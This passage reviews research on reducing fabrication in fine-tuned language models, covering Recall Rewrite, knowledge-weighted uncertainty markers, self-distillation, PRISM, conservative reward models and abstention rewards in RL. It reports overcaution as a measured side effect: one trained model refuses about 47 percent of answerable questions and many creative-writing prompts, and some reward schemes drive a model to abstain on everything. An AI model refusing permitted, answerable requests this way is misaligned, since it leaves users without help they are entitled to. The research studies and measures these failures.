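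The model also refused questions it should have answered. Becker and colleagues tested it on RefuNQ, where half the questions contain a made-up concept. After Recall Rewrite, the model refused 79 percent of the questions with made-up concepts, compared with 51 percent after standard SFT. Judging from the published scores, it also refused about 47 percent of the answerable questions, compared with 24 percent after standard SFT. On a test of following precise instructions, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing, which don't depend on knowing obscure facts.

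Recall Rewrite is also expensive to run. The base model had to give more than a hundred answers for each demonstration, and GPT-5 mini had to write the questions, check the answers and rewrite the text. A developer would have to repeat the process for every new base model, because each can recall different facts. Becker and colleagues consider the method more useful as a precise diagnostic tool than as a way to prepare large training sets.

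### Teaching the model to mark its doubts

A model can also learn to warn the user when its answer may be wrong. If it learns this too broadly, it also warns on questions it can answer correctly, and users may stop paying attention to the warnings. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) tries to prevent this with knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, which measures the base model's knowledge of each training fact and uses the result to set how strongly to train on that fact.

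The base model answers each training question five times, each time after seeing three different example questions. A larger model judges the answers, and the share it marks correct is the knowledge score K. Training then multiplies the question's SFT loss by

weight = (5K + 1) / 6

A question gets a weight of 1 if the base model answers it correctly in all five attempts, 0.5 if it does so in two, and 1/6 if it never does. For questions the model never answers correctly, the developers also add a special "I don't know" marker after the correct answer.

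The trained model therefore answers first, then adds the marker if it has learned to treat the answer as uncertain. Putting the marker last worked better than putting it first or replacing the answer with it. When the model writes the marker last, it can take the answer into account.

The experiments used Llama 3.2 3B and compared the method with R-Tuning, an earlier technique that sorts training questions into known and unknown and marks the unknown ones. The table shows how often each trained model marked its answers as doubtful. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

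| Test | Method | Correct answers marked | Wrong answers marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general knowledge) | R-Tuning | 50% | 90% |
| HaluEval (general knowledge) | Knowledge-weighted | 11% | 56% |
| MedQA (medicine) | R-Tuning | 75% | 90% |
| MedQA (medicine) | Knowledge-weighted | 22% | 51% |
| SciQ (science) | R-Tuning | 44% | 74% |
| SciQ (science) | Knowledge-weighted | 4% | 22% |

Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning greatly reduced needless warnings, but it also left many more errors unflagged. On SciQ, nearly four fifths of the wrong answers came without a warning. This may be partly because the developers added the marker only to questions that the base model never got right, so one lucky guess in five attempts exempted a question. The better method depends on the use. For example, a medical user may accept many needless warnings to avoid a single confident mistake.

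Weighting the questions helped, because with equal weights the model put the marker on about twice as many correct answers. With both the weights and the marker, accuracy was slightly lower than with ordinary SFT on HaluEval (29.8 percent, down from 31.0) and MedQA (18.5 percent, down from 20.4), and hardly changed on SciQ. The marker seems to cause this loss, because the weights alone gave an average of 39.2 percent over the three tests, compared with 38.0 percent for ordinary SFT.

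The weighting gives the most weight to facts that the model always gets right, but Gekhman and colleagues found in their PaLM 2 experiments that partly known facts made the best training examples. Giving the most weight to facts with middling scores might improve accuracy more, but the study didn't test this.

### Protecting old facts while learning new ones

Self-distillation can reduce how much a model forgets, a problem that warnings and refusals don't fix. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* reports that in its Qwen experiments, self-distillation reduced the drop in accuracy on well-known facts from about 15 percentage points to about 2.

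In self-distillation, an earlier version of the model serves as its teacher. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on known facts only, so that it learned the form of the answers, and saved a frozen copy. They then trained the model on both known and unknown facts with

total loss = SFT loss + λ · KL(copy, model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the copy's. They set λ to 1.

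Self-distillation doesn't prevent the model from learning new facts. Suppose the frozen copy gives the right country for an unfamiliar place a probability of 4 percent. Ignoring a temperature setting in the full formula, the total loss is smallest when the model raises that to (1 + 0.04) / 2, or 52 percent. The right country is then the most probable answer, and the other countries share the remaining 48 percent in the same proportions as in the copy. Ordinary SFT would keep pushing the probability towards 100 percent. In the experiment, the model trained with self-distillation ended less than 1.5 points behind the model trained with ordinary SFT in learning the new facts.

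Methods that restrict changes to the model's parameters worked much less well. Several left accuracy on well-known facts at 78 to 84 percent, compared with 91 percent for self-distillation. Kaplan and colleagues attribute the difference to interference between similar facts, which changes the probabilities of particular answers. Self-distillation protects those probabilities directly, while a limit on the overall size of parameter changes doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

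If the new facts don't matter, a developer can keep the model from learning them. Kaplan and colleagues did this by training only the attention layers. The model still gave well-known facts correctly 93.1 percent of the time, compared with 78.0 percent after ordinary SFT, but it learned only 1 percent of the new facts, compared with about 95 percent under ordinary SFT. Training only the feed-forward layers, which store many facts, caused as much forgetting as ordinary SFT.

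The researchers also tried both remedies in their Alpaca experiment. The table shows the model's final accuracy on facts it had known well and how often a judge preferred its answers on AlpacaEval.

| Training | Accuracy on known facts | Preferred answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 82.0% | 38.8% |
| Ordinary SFT | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 86.0% | 47.2% |

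Self-distillation did better than ordinary SFT on both accuracy and helpfulness, answering about 13 more of the 229 test questions correctly. Training only the attention layers preserved the most facts but lost some of the improvement in helpfulness. The comparison between the two measures is slightly uneven, because the preference figures come from the fourth pass over the data and the accuracy figures from the last. Self-distillation also requires extra computation, because the frozen copy has to process the training text.

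All the accuracy tests used facts that the base model knew, so they don't show whether either remedy reduces fabrication. Training only the attention layers might not reduce it. A model that can't store an unfamiliar answer can still learn to answer unfamiliar questions directly, since that also lowers the loss.

### Holding back confidence in risky claims

*PRISM* also changes the update, but its aim is to prevent overconfidence. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026) mark the factual claims in each training answer and give each sentence a risk score r from 0 to 1, which is higher when the sentence has less support. A sentence also inherits the risk of any earlier sentence it relies on. For the factual tokens in risky sentences, PRISM adds a penalty proportional to

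λ · r · [−log(1 − p)]

where p is the model's probability for the demonstrated token. As p approaches 1, the penalty grows without limit. The SFT loss still pushes p up, so the model settles at a somewhat lower confidence than it would otherwise reach.

PRISM applies the penalty only if the demonstrated token is the model's first choice and would still be after its probability was multiplied by 1 − r, where r is the sentence's risk. This prevents the penalty from steering the model towards a different claim that may be no better. It also means that sentences with the maximum risk of 1 never get the penalty, because the multiplied probability would be zero.

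Compared with ordinary SFT, PRISM raised the average score on three factual tests from 74.0 to 74.5 for Qwen3 4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 for Qwen3 8B and from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. Averages on general tests rose too. But the result depends on the strength of the penalty, λ. Of the four values Xu and colleagues tried on Qwen3 4B, only 0.1 beat ordinary SFT on both averages.

These tests reveal little about fabrication from memory. One measures whether an answer agrees with a text in the prompt, and the other two supply five retrieved passages with each question. PRISM may have made the models better at using the passages. Its risk scores also reflect how well a statement is supported, and a true, well-supported fact could still be new to the base model.

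### Training on scores for truth

The released versions of Olmo 3 Instruct 7B suggest that later training can reduce fabrication without losing true information. The share of supported claims in the model's biographies rose from 30.7 percent after SFT to 51.8 percent after RL. Refusals rose too, but the number of supported claims increased from 4,638 to 4,860, whereas it fell with Recall Rewrite. Unsupported claims fell from about 10,500 to 4,500. The final model wrote fewer biographies, but each contained nearly twice as many supported claims on average.

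Becker and colleagues also applied Recall Rewrite to the Olmo 3 7B base model. The resulting model's supported share on biographies was 47.3 percent, below that of the final Olmo model. On WildHalu it reached 82.7 percent, while the released versions scored between 76.6 and 78.5 percent at every stage. The released models' large gain on biographies therefore didn't carry over to a broader range of subjects. The two sets of models learned from very different data, so this isn't a controlled comparison of SFT with RL.

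RL for truthfulness needs a reliable way to check facts, and a reward model may lack the necessary knowledge. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether answers to factual questions were correct. If all the unfamiliar answers in the training data were correct, the reward model tended to rate other unfamiliar answers as correct even when they were wrong, and if all were wrong, it tended to rate others as wrong. Like chat models, reward models therefore guess blindly about unfamiliar material.

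A reward model probably does more harm by overrating false claims than by underrating true ones. Rewarding an invented detail during RL trains the chat model to invent more, while underrating a true detail may only train it to leave that detail out. Kang and colleagues therefore built "conservative" reward models, which give unfamiliar claims low scores.

The standard and conservative reward models learned from answers written by different language models. For the standard version, GPT-3.5 wrote biographies and plot summaries, and a fact-checking program awarded 2 points for each correct fact and subtracted 3 for each incorrect one. Many of the correct facts were unfamiliar to the reward model, so its training data included high scores for unfamiliar claims. For the conservative version, the answers came from Llama 2 7B, the base model for the reward model. Its answers about unfamiliar subjects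 were mostly wrong, so the reward model learned to associate unfamiliar claims with low scores.

| Training | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 47% | 45% |
| RL with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| RL with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The conservative version gave at least as many true facts as SFT and far fewer false ones, though with less detail on unfamiliar subjects. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet series, the SFT model produced a made-up description of a small yellow dog who lived with a boy named Jimmy. The RL model's answer described it only as a series of short films featuring puppets. This method still needs outside fact-checking to label the reward model's training data, but far fewer checks than scoring every answer during RL would require.

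The standard reward model has a problem similar to the one in the failed DPO experiment on Llama 2 7B. In that experiment, the preferred biographies contained facts that only the search tool could supply, so training rewarded Llama for making unfamiliar claims.

### Rewarding abstention

For short questions with known answers, a program can score correctness, but the developer has to decide how to score an abstention. *TruthRL* (2025) explains why this choice matters using two answers to the same question, one an abstention and the other a fabrication. If both score −1, neither has an advantage and training doesn't favour either. If the fabrication scores −1 and the abstention scores 0, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. This gives the abstention an advantage of 1 and the fabrication an advantage of −1, so the model learns to abstain more often.

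*KARL* (2026) shows how such a scheme can make a model abstain too much. For example, a model might give 16 answers to a question, 12 of them wrong and 4 abstentions. If a wrong answer scores −1 and an abstention 0, each abstention has an advantage of about 1.73. If an abstention scores −0.9 instead, the advantage is still 1.73, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. Early in training, groups with only wrong answers and abstentions dominate what the model learns about abstaining. It can then start to abstain on everything, and once all 16 answers are abstentions, no answer has an advantage and the model stops learning. *KARL* proposes replacing the fixed rewards with a method that takes account of the model's knowledge. It also found that a reward with only two levels, right or not right, improved accuracy but eliminated abstention.

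The size of the abstention reward does matter when a group also contains correct answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing this reward directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards considerably reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. Teaching abstention with SFT beforehand could also help if done carefully, which supports Goldberg's suggestion to teach the phrase "I don't know" before RL.

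RL can also make fabrication worse when abstaining is never rewarded. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) studied mathematics problems that were unsolvable because they left out necessary information or were ambiguous. Standard RL could cut models' refusal rates by 80 percent or more, and the models confidently gave answers instead. Making 10 percent of the RL problems unanswerable largely restored appropriate refusals, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. The same share might not be enough for factual questions, because noticing that a problem lacks information is a different skill from noticing that one has never learned a fact.

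Preference training can also make a model's answers less accurate. Lin and colleagues found that standard rewards often favour longer, more detailed answers, which give a model more opportunities to state something false. FLAME therefore uses a separate score for factual accuracy.

Most of these remedies act on different stages of training, so developers could combine them, for example by using self-distillation to protect known facts during SFT and then rewarding abstention during RL. The effects may not add up, though, since RL that never rewards abstention could undo the caution a model learned from demonstrations. Becker and colleagues didn't test whether the gains from Recall Rewrite survive later preference training or RL.
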